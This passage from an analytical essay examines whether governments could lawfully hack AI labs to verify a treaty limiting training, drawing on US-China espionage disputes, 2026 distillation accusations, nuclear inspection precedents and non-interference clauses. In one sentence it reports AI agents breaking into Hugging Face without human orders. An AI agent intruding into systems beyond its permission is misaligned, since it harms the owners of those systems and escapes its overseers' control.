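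MIRI's draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in countries outside the agreement, and to support one another's use of national technical means against those countries. The parties can promise not to obstruct such operations, and in Article I they undertake to assist "reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-party states, or at least not to impede them. None of this makes the hacking lawful towards the country that is hacked. If France stayed outside the agreement and American and Chinese agencies cooperated to copy files from a data center there, France could complain about both countries, even though they could not complain about each other.

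## Spying on companies for security and for commercial gain

Most records that would show whether a country was complying with an AI treaty are on private companies' networks. The United States accepts that governments spy on foreign companies to protect national security, but objects when they steal trade secrets to help their own companies compete. Checking treaty compliance is a security purpose, so hacking an AI lab to do it might seem acceptable under this distinction, although the lab's files would also be very valuable to its competitors.

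### The 2014 indictment

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries, including U.S. Steel and the United Steelworkers union. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Prosecutors alleged that the officers conspired to steal information useful to the victims' Chinese competitors, some of them state-owned (AIST, *U.S. Charges Chinese Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations, Labor Organization*, 2014).

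In remarks quoted in eWEEK's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*, Eric Holder, then attorney general, said, "All nations are involved in intelligence gathering." He said this case was different because hackers working for a state had used intelligence tools "to gain commercial advantage".

*US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (Tandon, 2014) reports that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said that Edward Snowden's leaks had demonstrated American "hypocrisy and arrogance". The accusation of hypocrisy assumes no important difference between spying for security and spying for profit. Washington's case rested on that difference, which Beijing had not accepted in May 2014.

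### The understanding of September 2015

The United States added the threat of sanctions in April 2015, when President Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. In September he called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

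On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two presidents announced what Obama called a "common understanding" (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other private business data, with the intent of giving companies or industries a competitive edge (Conventus Law, 2015). The governments also set up a high-level dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how well each responded to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. Obama was openly doubtful, saying, "The question now is: Are words followed by action?" (Associated Press, 2015, *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*).

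Because of the condition about intent, the promise does not cover ordinary spying. A government that copied a foreign AI model to study its military uses would not break the promise, however much it harmed the company that owned the model. A government that hacked a lab only to check compliance with a treaty would not break it either. The promise also covers only what a government does or knowingly supports, so it does not apply to companies that steal on their own initiative.

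The leaders of the G20, which includes both countries, addressed the subject in paragraph 26 of their communiqué that November. The CCDCOE cites that paragraph, and principles the G7 adopted in May 2016, in describing international efforts to curb economic cyber espionage. The communiqué is a political statement, and neither it nor the understanding is a treaty.

### Why Chinese intrusions fell

The best-known measurement of what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye. It counted 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them into American networks, between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic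 Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) concluded that China appeared to be abiding by its pledge.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the timing does not support crediting the pledge with most of it. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, but suggested that China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

FireEye's analysts attribute the decline to several causes. Xi was centralising the military's cyber forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail, beginning with FireEye's February 2013 report on a Chinese army unit. The United States had brought charges and threatened sanctions. Kevin Mandia of FireEye thought all of these had helped, according to NDTV.

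The indictment fits the timing best among the American measures, since the decline began within weeks of it. But Xi's crackdown was under way in the same months, and it would have stopped some officers from hacking companies for private gain whatever Washington did. We can't separate the effects of these causes from a single episode. If the crackdown was the main cause, the record is little evidence of whether a state will keep a promise not to steal.

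The count is imperfect, partly because FireEye could see mainly its customers' networks. The blog emptywheel complained that the report did not break down where the decline occurred, and that the recent figures might rise once companies discovered intrusions that had begun months or years earlier. Better concealment would also look like a decline. FireEye describes one group that replaced its tools after a report exposed them, adding features to avoid detection. These problems probably can't fully explain a fall of more than 90%, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

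The intrusions that continued were hard to classify. One group entered an American software company's network in December 2012, came back in 2014 to package files on navigation projects, and returned in early 2016 to look at files on the same project without copying any out. The group may have been following the new rules, or it may have found nothing new worth taking. A senior American official told reporters that the government was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

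FireEye's data stop in June 2016, so they can't show whether the decline lasted. Ten years later, American agencies were accusing China of spying for both security and commercial gain. In August 2026 the NSA (2026) joined a warning about QTFY, a China-linked hacking group with military targets. Holder had said that all nations conduct this kind of espionage. Two weeks after the warning, the NSA joined the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in accusing Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of American models.

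### The 2026 disputes over copying models

The 2026 accusations concern distillation, in which developers train a less capable model on the outputs of a more capable one. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, a reprint of the agencies' announcement, calls distillation a valid training method that companies can misuse to acquire competitors' capabilities faster and more cheaply than by developing them. The agencies say Chinese companies have misused it this way since at least late 2024 and used cloud providers, resellers, shared subscriptions and proxy networks to hide it.

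In distillation, someone poses as a customer, asks a model a great many questions and keeps the answers, but does not get the weights. This differs from the intrusion a treaty verifier would carry out. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could have passed for ordinary users.

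The American government's language grew harsher during the year. In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract the capabilities of American models (Eadicicco, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*, 2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns and list those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both measures). In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation played a vital role in open innovation, but that large-scale, covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S.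 technology" was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The advisory of 8 September called the Chinese companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). It said that the Chinese companies had violated American companies' terms of use by gaining unauthorised access, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. Breaking a company's terms of use is much less serious than the hacking and economic espionage charged in 2014.

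China denies the accusation and objects to the idea that distillation is theft. In April, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In July, the commerce ministry accused Washington of "stigmatizing Chinese companies" (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*). It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United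 States*).

After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no legal basis. It called distillation a "neutral technical approach" that developers use worldwide, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

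Washington thus judges distillation by its purpose, scale and secrecy, while Beijing judges it by the technique, which is common. The American complaint would easily meet the 2015 understanding's condition about intent, since the companies wanted to compete, but it is doubtful that it would meet the others. A government that merely knows what its companies are doing does not necessarily "knowingly support" it, and it is debatable whether answers that a company sells to its customers are trade secrets. The understanding would apply far better to an intelligence service that broke into a lab and gave the lab's model weights to a company at home.

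### No such distinction in general international law

The CCDCOE reports that several authors, including the Tallinn Manual's experts, see no distinction in general international law between economic cyber espionage and other kinds. On the prevailing view, customary law does not specifically prohibit stealing trade secrets, though the CCDCOE cites Russell Buchan for the opposing view. A UN group of government experts listed norms for states' conduct in cyberspace in July 2015 and did not mention economic espionage, but that was two months before the US-China understanding, so the list can't show whether opinion changed afterwards.

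Trade law offers a company little more help. There is no international consensus that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property protects trade secrets against a foreign state's spies. It is also unclear whether the company could sue that state in the courts of the company's own country, where foreign governments usually have immunity. Häger and Dackö, writing for the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, argue that economic espionage that infringes intellectual property resembles commercial activity, for which a state can't claim immunity. If they are right, a lab whose model weights ended up with a foreign competitor might have a case against the government that took them.

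The lack of a legal distinction between spying for security and spying for commercial gain is also a problem for verifiers. If motive doesn't determine whether an intrusion is lawful, a government that hacked a lab to check compliance with a treaty would still have to answer the objections about sovereignty. A treaty could draw the distinction that general international law lacks, as SALT's clause did by protecting only collection meant for verification.

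### Purpose, data and use

The American distinction between spying for security and spying for commercial gain is hard to apply to AI labs because their products are both commercial goods and strategic assets. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect the leading models from theft by foreign adversaries. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, he also barred suppliers from disabling, without government approval, AI systems that American forces depend on. If a company's models serve both office workers and soldiers, a foreign intelligence service that copies one can truthfully say it did so for national security.

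FireEye faced a milder version of this problem with navigation technology, which is useful to both armies and businesses. Its analysts wrote that such cases were difficult to characterise "without visibility into the data's end use". A treaty could distinguish spying for security from spying for commercial gain by the spy's purpose, the kind of data taken, or what happens to the data afterwards.

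The 2015 understanding uses purpose as its criterion. This matches what most people find objectionable about commercial spying, but purposes are hard to prove, are often mixed, and can change. An agency may copy a file to check compliance and decide two years later to share it with a domestic company.

A rule based on the type of data would let a verifier take some things, such as records of which jobs ran on which chips, but not others, such as model weights. Nobody would have to prove the spy's intent, and a lab with good logs might be able to show what the intruder copied. But the rule can't perfectly separate verification data from commercial secrets. A competitor could work out roughly what a lab is spending and when to expect its next model from a record that 20,000 chips have been working on one job for a month. And a treaty that restricted training methods would make those methods,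 which are among a lab's most valuable secrets, relevant to verification.

How a state uses the information it takes is the best evidence of commercial theft, since giving a company its rival's files leaves little doubt about the purpose. But this evidence comes too late to prevent the harm, and the use is easy to hide. An analyst could save a competitor months without handing over any files, through a short conversation about which training method worked.

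For a treaty, the most practical criterion is the kind of data collected, because the parties can specify it in advance and a lab can partly check it. A second condition on purpose would still be useful, so that a government could not collect permitted records in order to sell them.

### One intrusion, three verdicts

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^25 operations and an intelligence agency suspects a foreign lab of exceeding the limit. The agency hacks into the lab's network and finds a job that used 20,000 chips for 40 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (an assumed round number), the run took about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the limit. To check compliance, the agency needs only the number of chips, their type and the length of the job. But its officers also copy the model weights and the training recipe, meaning the code, settings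 and mixture of data the lab used.

The agency might defend the extra copying by saying that the recipe confirms the job was a training run and not something permitted, or that it needed the weights to find out whether the lab had submitted the real model for safety testing. The defence of copying the recipe is plausible, although the officers could have read the relevant lines without keeping the rest. The defence of copying the weights is weaker, because the agency could have left them where they were and taken only a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

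| What the agency does | Judged by purpose | Judged by kind of data | Judged by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the job records | Verification | Verification | Verification |
| Copies the recipe and weights and stores them unread | Depends on why it took them | Theft | Not yet theft |
| Studies the weights for its own military | Security espionage | Theft | Security espionage |
| Gives the recipe to a company at home | Theft, if it intended this when it copied the recipe | Already theft | Theft |

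The American distinction between spying for security and spying for commercial gain would do little to protect a lab's most valuable asset, its model weights. An agency that studied the weights for military purposes would no longer be verifying compliance, but it would not breach the 2015 understanding, because it would not be seeking a commercial advantage.

Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart. The lab has the best chance, at least when the weights are copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost two days, which an alert security team might notice. Job records and recipes are both small files, though, and if the logs are incomplete, the lab may know only that someone could have read both.

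Other governments would know even less, since they would have only the lab's accusation and the agency's denial. They might become suspicious if a company in the agency's country released a similar model a year later, but the company could say that its engineers had found the same methods themselves, or had distilled their model from the public answers of the lab's model. The Moonshot dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to settle such an argument. It can also be unclear whether the intruders were acting for the state. FireEye's 72 groups seemed to include contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers, and a contractor hired to verify a treaty could sell the recipe without the government's knowledge.

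China would have a similar worry about American verifiers. The April memo commits the US government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns. The purpose is defensive, and the intelligence covers attacks on those companies, not Chinese labs' methods. But the agencies that would hack Chinese labs to verify a treaty might be the same ones that brief Anthropic and OpenAI, and China could not check what they told the companies.

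## What hacked evidence could prove about compliance

Even if a verifier copied only job records and shared nothing with its own country's companies, it would still have to work out what the records proved, and that would depend on which limit it was checking.

### What each limit would need

For a cap on training, job records show the size of a job but not always whether it was training or answering customers' questions. To help tell them apart, Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests software that sorts jobs by power draw, memory use and the organisation that submitted them. Scher assumes a cooperative operator, but an intruder with the same measurements could draw the same conclusions. A careful cheater might still split one run into several jobs with different names, each below the cap, so the intruder would need months of records to add them up.

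Stolen records are most useful when there is an official account to compare them with. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would have operators declare what their chips are doing. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that even false declarations help, because a cheater has to tell more detailed lies. One of his examples comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. Syria bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and told the agency it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Filtering acid is not itself suspicious, so the documents mattered mainly because they contradicted Syria's account. The agency concluded that Syria had very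 likely tried to build a secret reactor.

To find an undeclared cluster, an intruder would want inventories and purchase records. If a company had declared 20,000 AI chips but its books listed 30,000, the other parties would want to know where the rest were, and the books might not give an address. Public data have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips.

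Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found only two that listed cyber or signals intelligence as a way to detect hidden capacity. They did not estimate how small a facility these methods could detect, because the methods rely on traces that a careful owner can suppress.

Banned research might barely show in a cluster's job records. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Eight chips are 0.04% of a 20,000-chip cluster. An intruder would learn more from notes, code and messages because, as Scher points out, researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. Messages would also be the best evidence of intent to evade, for example if a manager told an engineer to split a run so that no part exceeded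 the cap. But a message may be a joke or a plan later rejected, and it doesn't show that the government knew.

### What an intruder would miss

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. A government that ran one would presumably keep it disconnected from the internet, out of reach of most remote hacking. An intruder could instead look for traces on ordinary networks, such as a supplier's invoices or a power company's records. These might show that a project existed, but probably not what it was training.

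Partial access can be misleading too. If the lab in the last section's example had split its forbidden run equally among five sites, the agency, seeing only one of them, would have counted about 5.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the cap, and concluded that the lab was complying.

The data may also be false. A lab that expects spies could leave harmless-looking records for them to find, which might breach a non-interference clause. Someone who wanted the treaty to collapse could plant evidence of cheating that never happened. Comparing files on the same network offers little protection if the same person wrote them, so the verifier needs evidence from outside the network. If the logs show an idle cluster while its cooling towers are removing 10 megawatts of heat, either someone has altered the logs or the intruder has found the wrong ones.

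Finding no evidence of a violation is the hardest result to interpret, because even reading every file at a declared data center reveals little about undeclared ones. Satellites can look for undeclared sites, but mainly large ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. One image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if the owner is actively hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

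At the chip speed assumed in the last section, a site of 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and MIRI's stricter limit of 10^24 in about three days.

### A clean search in numbers

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a new observation should change a probability. For a search that finds nothing, it can be written as:

odds of cheating after the search = odds before × (chance of a clean result if the rival is cheating ÷ chance of a clean result if it is complying)

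If a search is almost as likely to find nothing in a cheating state as in an honest one, a clean result gives the verifier almost no evidence about compliance.

Suppose a government believes there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. Its hackers can read the job records of every declared data center, and they would recognise a forbidden run there 80% of the time. If the rival is complying, they still raise a false alarm 2% of the time, perhaps by mistaking a permitted job for a forbidden one. Declared sites are the obvious place to look, so suppose 90% of cheaters would use a separate network the hackers can't see. These numbers are invented for illustration.

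In 1,000 such cases, the rival is cheating in 200 and uses a separate network in 180 of those. The hackers catch 16 of the other 20 cheaters and miss 4, so 184 of the 200 look clean. Of the 800 compliant rivals, 784 also look clean. Cheaters account for 184 of the 968 clean results, or 19%. A clean result therefore lowers the government's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to 19%.

| Share of cheaters who use a separate network | Chance of cheating after a clean result | Chance of cheating after an alarm |
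|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 90.9% |
| Half | 13.3% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 50.0% |

More skilled hackers would make a clean result only slightly more reliable. Even if they recognised every forbidden run on the declared networks, a clean result would still leave an 18.7% chance of cheating, because the cheating could be on a network they can't see.

An alarm is more informative than a clean result. Even in the worst row of the table, it raises the probability of cheating from 20% to 50%, which is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for a public accusation. The figure is only 50% because the hackers catch so few cheaters that false alarms are as common as correct ones, with 16 of each.

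The share of cheaters who would use a separate network matters most here, but nobody knows it. It depends partly on how easily a cheater could get untracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, which leaves plenty for cheating outside declared sites. If a treaty tracked chips well enough to account for most of these, cheaters would more often have to use declared sites, and finding no violations there would be meaningful evidence of compliance. Hacking declared networks is therefore most informative when other methods already make it hard to cheat elsewhere.

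### Evidence that gives away its source

A government whose hackers find a violation has to decide whether to show anyone the evidence. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back because doing so could expose their sources and methods.

Deciding whether to publish evidence is harder when it comes from hacking. After a government publishes a satellite photograph, the satellite keeps passing overhead, although the target may build a roof over the site. If the government publishes a copied job record, the target's engineers may be able to work out which system it came from, and perhaps which account had read it. Once they removed the intruder, the accuser could no longer check whether the violation had stopped. The accuser would also have admitted to an intrusion that many governments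 consider unlawful.

The accuser could remove the identifying details, but that would give other governments less reason to believe the rest. Anyone can forge a text log, and the accused would certainly say so. A treaty could make copied records easier to authenticate by requiring labs to sign the originals cryptographically. Scher mentions a signed ledger of a lab's code, kept for later audit. But a cheating lab could leave the forbidden job out of its signed records, and a lab incriminated by those records could claim that the hackers had stolen its signing key.

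Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that can analyse sensitive intelligence and act on it while protecting it from wide dissemination. MIRI's draft would not provide that protection in a dispute between the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, so American evidence against China would go straight to China.

Governments may also keep quiet to protect the treaty itself. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations often weakens international rules, because it reveals how common violations are and makes them seem more threatening to other states. If so, a government might reasonably decide not to disclose evidence of a small breach.

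### How nuclear inspectors use intelligence

The IAEA regularly acts on intelligence that it did not collect and often can't publish. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declared sites. According to Mauricio Baker, the original system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, notably with agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit nearly any location in a country. Tips from national intelligence agencies help inspectors decide where to go. No nuclear arms control treaty requires intelligence agencies to share what they know, and Baker describes the sharing as informal and inconsistent.

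Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, thinks intelligence agencies and international inspectors complement each other. The agencies are better at finding preliminary evidence of secret activity, while inspectors are better placed to confirm or disprove it because states see them as legitimate and let them in. He writes that sharing intelligence with inspectors is controversial but seems to have become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran's nuclear programme.

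Baker warns that documents from an intelligence agency might be fake. The accused state could best prove a forgery by examining the originals, but the agency that supplied them may refuse to release them for fear of exposing its source. The accused state then has to answer a charge without seeing the evidence, and refusing to answer looks like guilt. Inspectors can make this worse by keeping their own methods secret. Hibbs (2012) reported in *Intel Inside* that specialists had spent the previous decade changing the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to its member states.

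Inspectors can get around doubts about a document by collecting their own evidence. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for nuclear particles. If they find particles that the state can't explain, it no longer matters much whether the original tip was genuine. AI work leaves no equivalent residue. Inspectors could count the chips in an undeclared building, but if a lab had deleted the logs and weights from a forbidden training run, they might find only ordinary computers.

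### What the test-ban treaty accepts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires a state to base an inspection request on data from the international monitoring stations, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means used consistently with international law, or on both (verification article, paragraph 37, in the text from the treaty's organisation, CTBTO 2023). During the negotiations, some states wanted to exclude national technical means because they expected the countries with the best technology to use it in a discriminatory way, but the United States insisted on including these means (*Article IV*, an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists).

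Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a hacked training log might count as technical information, but only if the hacking was lawful. Paragraph 37 does not repeat the article's earlier reference to sovereignty, but this probably makes no difference, since that reference names sovereignty as one of the principles. Employees' messages would be harder to use, even if lawfully hacked, because they are not obviously technical.

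The procedure would also force the accuser to reveal its evidence quickly. The accused state receives the request within six hours, and the other parties receive it within 24. The accused then has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 of its 51 members must approve. Few governments would vote for an inspection based on a log whose origin the accuser refused to explain. The accused could also delete the records of a training run within those 96 hours, though it probably couldn't empty a 10,000-chip data center unnoticed.

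But paragraph 37 does not require a state to disclose what first made it suspicious. A government could use a hacked inventory to decide where to point a satellite, then base its inspection request entirely on the images. The council would never see the inventory, and the accused state might never learn of the intrusion. This would not make an unlawful intrusion lawful, but the case for inspection would no longer depend on the hacked evidence.

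Hacked evidence is therefore more useful as a tip about where to inspect than as proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that satellite images and public reports are likely to help find hidden data centers, especially when inspectors can visit suspect sites. Hacking would help most with undeclared clusters, because the chips and buildings would still be there when inspectors arrive. It would help less with a finished training run or banned research, where inspectors may find only the files the lab chose to keep.

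Hacked evidence might still convince the government that collected it, because that government knows how it got the files, even if it can't rule out that somebody planted them. That could be enough to make it reconsider its own compliance, but it would not persuade its allies or win a vote for an inspection. Even where governments have a right to inspect, they may not use it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, and that no state has ever requested one.

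## Whether removing an intruder would breach a non-interference clause

A hacker can supply tips only until the lab's security team finds and removes the intruder, as security teams routinely do. The SALT agreements forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification. If an AI treaty repeated that promise and it covered hacking, a lab that removed an intruder from its own network could put its government in breach.

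### Jamming, shooting down, covering and locking

The SALT agreements did not define interference. In Arms Control Wonk's *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010), Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed the later treaties that repeated the promise not to interfere. They include the Russian-American missile treaties of 1987, 1991 and 2010. The only one he knew of outside the nuclear field was the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. He called national technical means a polite way of saying "spy satellites". None of these treaties was about computer networks, so comparison with physical cases is the best guide to what interference would mean there.

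Jamming a satellite's radio link or blinding its camera with a laser is the clearest case of interference, because it disables a collector that has a right to be in orbit. According to an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research centre in Philadelphia, treaties prohibit such interference but offer no remedy short of armed conflict. An article in The Space Review argues instead that jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) have no settled legal status. Both can be right, because a clause like SALT's binds only the states that signed it and protects only collectors used for verification.

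The Soviet Union would not have breached the SALT clause by shooting down a U-2 over its own territory, because the aircraft had no right to be there. This holds even though shooting down a spy plane disables it far more thoroughly than jamming does.

Covering a missile silo changes what a satellite can see without affecting the satellite itself. SALT treated this as deliberate concealment unless it was an existing construction practice, and the two were hard to tell apart. From 1973 the United States put temporary shelters over its Minuteman missile silos to keep out rain and snow during rebuilding work, and the Soviet Union objected. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report from the period, the Soviets dropped the matter after the Americans halved the size of the shelters. Changing what a satellite could see settled the dispute without the two sides having to agree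 on why the shelters were there.

Like removing an intruder, locking a door keeps observers out, but nobody would call it interference or concealment, because people lock doors whether or not a treaty exists.

Eviction, like jamming, acts directly on the collector, because the security team deletes the intruder's software or closes the account it was using. Patching, which closes a flaw in software before or after someone exploits it, is more like locking a door. The glossary in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *ABM Treaty* describes non-interference clauses as bans on "tampering" with the other side's equipment, and deleting software is certainly tampering. But the software sits on a machine in the evicting state's territory, so the closest comparison is the U-2. Whether eviction breaches the clause therefore depends on whether the intruder had a right to be in the network.

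### The argument that eviction is interference

A government whose hackers had lost their access might argue as follows:

- Hacking a lab to check its compliance is a national technical means.
- The hacking is consistent with international law.
- Eviction interferes with it.
- Therefore a state that evicts the hackers breaks its promise not to interfere.

Removing an intruder clearly interferes with the hacking, so whether it breaches the clause depends on whether the hacking is lawful. A government that relied on the SALT wording alone would have trouble defending the claim that it is. On the better reading, the clause covers only methods that both sides accept as lawful, and China does not seem to accept remote intrusion. A lab in Shanghai could therefore remove American hackers without putting China in breach. Drafters could settle whether hacking is a national technical means by adding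 a word to the definition, as MIRI's draft does with "cyber".

The argument is stronger between two governments that think copying data from abroad without causing harm does not violate sovereignty. Canada and New Zealand come close to this position. If they had a treaty with the SALT wording, New Zealand could argue that Canada was not allowed to remove New Zealand's hackers from a Canadian lab's network. Canada would be unlikely to accept this, and would probably reply that it had only denied that such copying was unlawful and had never agreed to let the hackers stay.

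The argument also assumes that the state removes the intruder. In 1972 the governments controlled the silos, but most of the networks in question here belong to companies. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a company's conduct does not normally count as its state's unless the state directs or controls it. In MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed the training limits, which makes it responsible for private training runs. The draft's promise not to interfere has no such wording and binds only the parties themselves, so on a strict reading a lab could remove any intruder as long as the government was not involved.

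Governments usually play some part in defending companies against hackers, as the NSA did in August when it warned about the China-linked group QTFY. If a company removed a Chinese verifier that used the same tools as a group named in such a warning, Beijing could say that Washington had organised the removal. To protect verifiers effectively, a treaty would have to make each government responsible for what its companies' security teams do, and those teams would then need to know which intruders they could remove.

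### Telling a verifier from a thief

Even if a treaty protected hacking because each party had consented in advance to the other reading its labs' job records, the labs would still have to keep out criminals, competitors, third countries' spies, and any of the other party's spies who tried to steal the model weights.

A security team can rarely tell who an intruder is from what it sees, such as a login at an odd hour or a program sending small amounts of data to an unfamiliar server. State hackers use stolen passwords, rented servers in other countries and criminals' tools partly to make themselves hard to identify. An intruder may also be acting without a person's orders, as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were.

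Even if a lab could usually tell treaty verifiers from other intruders, leaving the apparent verifiers in place would badly expose it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab finds 500 intruders over ten years, 10 of whom are verifiers. Its analysts recognise a verifier 90% of the time and mistake another intruder for one 10% of the time, though real analysts would probably do worse. If the lab removes only the intruders who don't look like verifiers, it leaves 9 verifiers and 49 others in place. Thieves would also learn to look like verifiers once that gave them immunity, so the number of others left in place would grow.

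Leaving a thief in the network is also a worse mistake than evicting a verifier, because an evicted verifier can complain or break in again, whereas a thief who copies the model weights has them for good. A careful security team would therefore evict intruders before identifying them.

If the verifier enters through a flaw in the job-scheduling software, anyone else who discovers the flaw can use it too. A duty to leave it open for the verifier would therefore also expose the system to other intruders.

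MIRI's draft would add another complication because it also permits sabotage. The draft does not stop the target from defending its network, and the promise not to interfere would not cover sabotage, since sabotage is not verification. A lab could then remove a saboteur but might have to tolerate an observer. When its security team first finds hidden software in the scheduler, it may not know whether a saboteur or an observer put it there.

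### Rules that might separate them

One possible rule would forbid eviction only if its purpose was to impede verification. SALT applied such a test to concealment, which had to be "deliberate", but not to interference. Interference could be accidental under the ABM Treaty, which had the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for complaints, consider "unintended interference", in an article reproduced in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Koplow (2014), in *An Inference about Interference*, relies on a similarly broad reading when he argues that a new test of a debris-creating anti-satellite weapon would already be illegal, because the debris would eventually interfere with satellites used for verification.

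It is less clear that accidental interference breached the ABM Treaty's non-interference clause. The treaty may have sent accidents to its commission so that the parties could discuss them without accusing each other. For computer networks, the only tolerable reading is that accidents aren't breaches, because a single software update can cut off an intruder nobody knew about. But a test of intent would reward labs for not investigating intruders, since a lab that doesn't know an intruder is a verifier can't have meant to evict one.

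Drafters could instead exempt ordinary security practice, as SALT exempted existing construction practices. SALT II, the unratified treaty of 1979, has a narrower exemption in the text that FAS reproduces, where a ban on developing certain ship-launched missiles does not affect "current practices for transporting ballistic missiles". But an exemption for current practices would not suit a network, because a lab that stopped updating its defences when the treaty was signed would soon be easy to steal from. A better standard would be whether the lab treats the verifier's intrusion as it treats intrusions at sites the treaty does not limit. If a company normally fixes serious flaws within two weeks, it could fix the flaw the verifier uses on the same schedule, but it would have to explain an emergency patch for that flaw alone.

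Encryption would need the same exemption, and the precedent is discouraging. SALT II banned encryption that impeded verification, which led to a long dispute over the encrypted flight data (telemetry) that Soviet missiles transmitted during tests.

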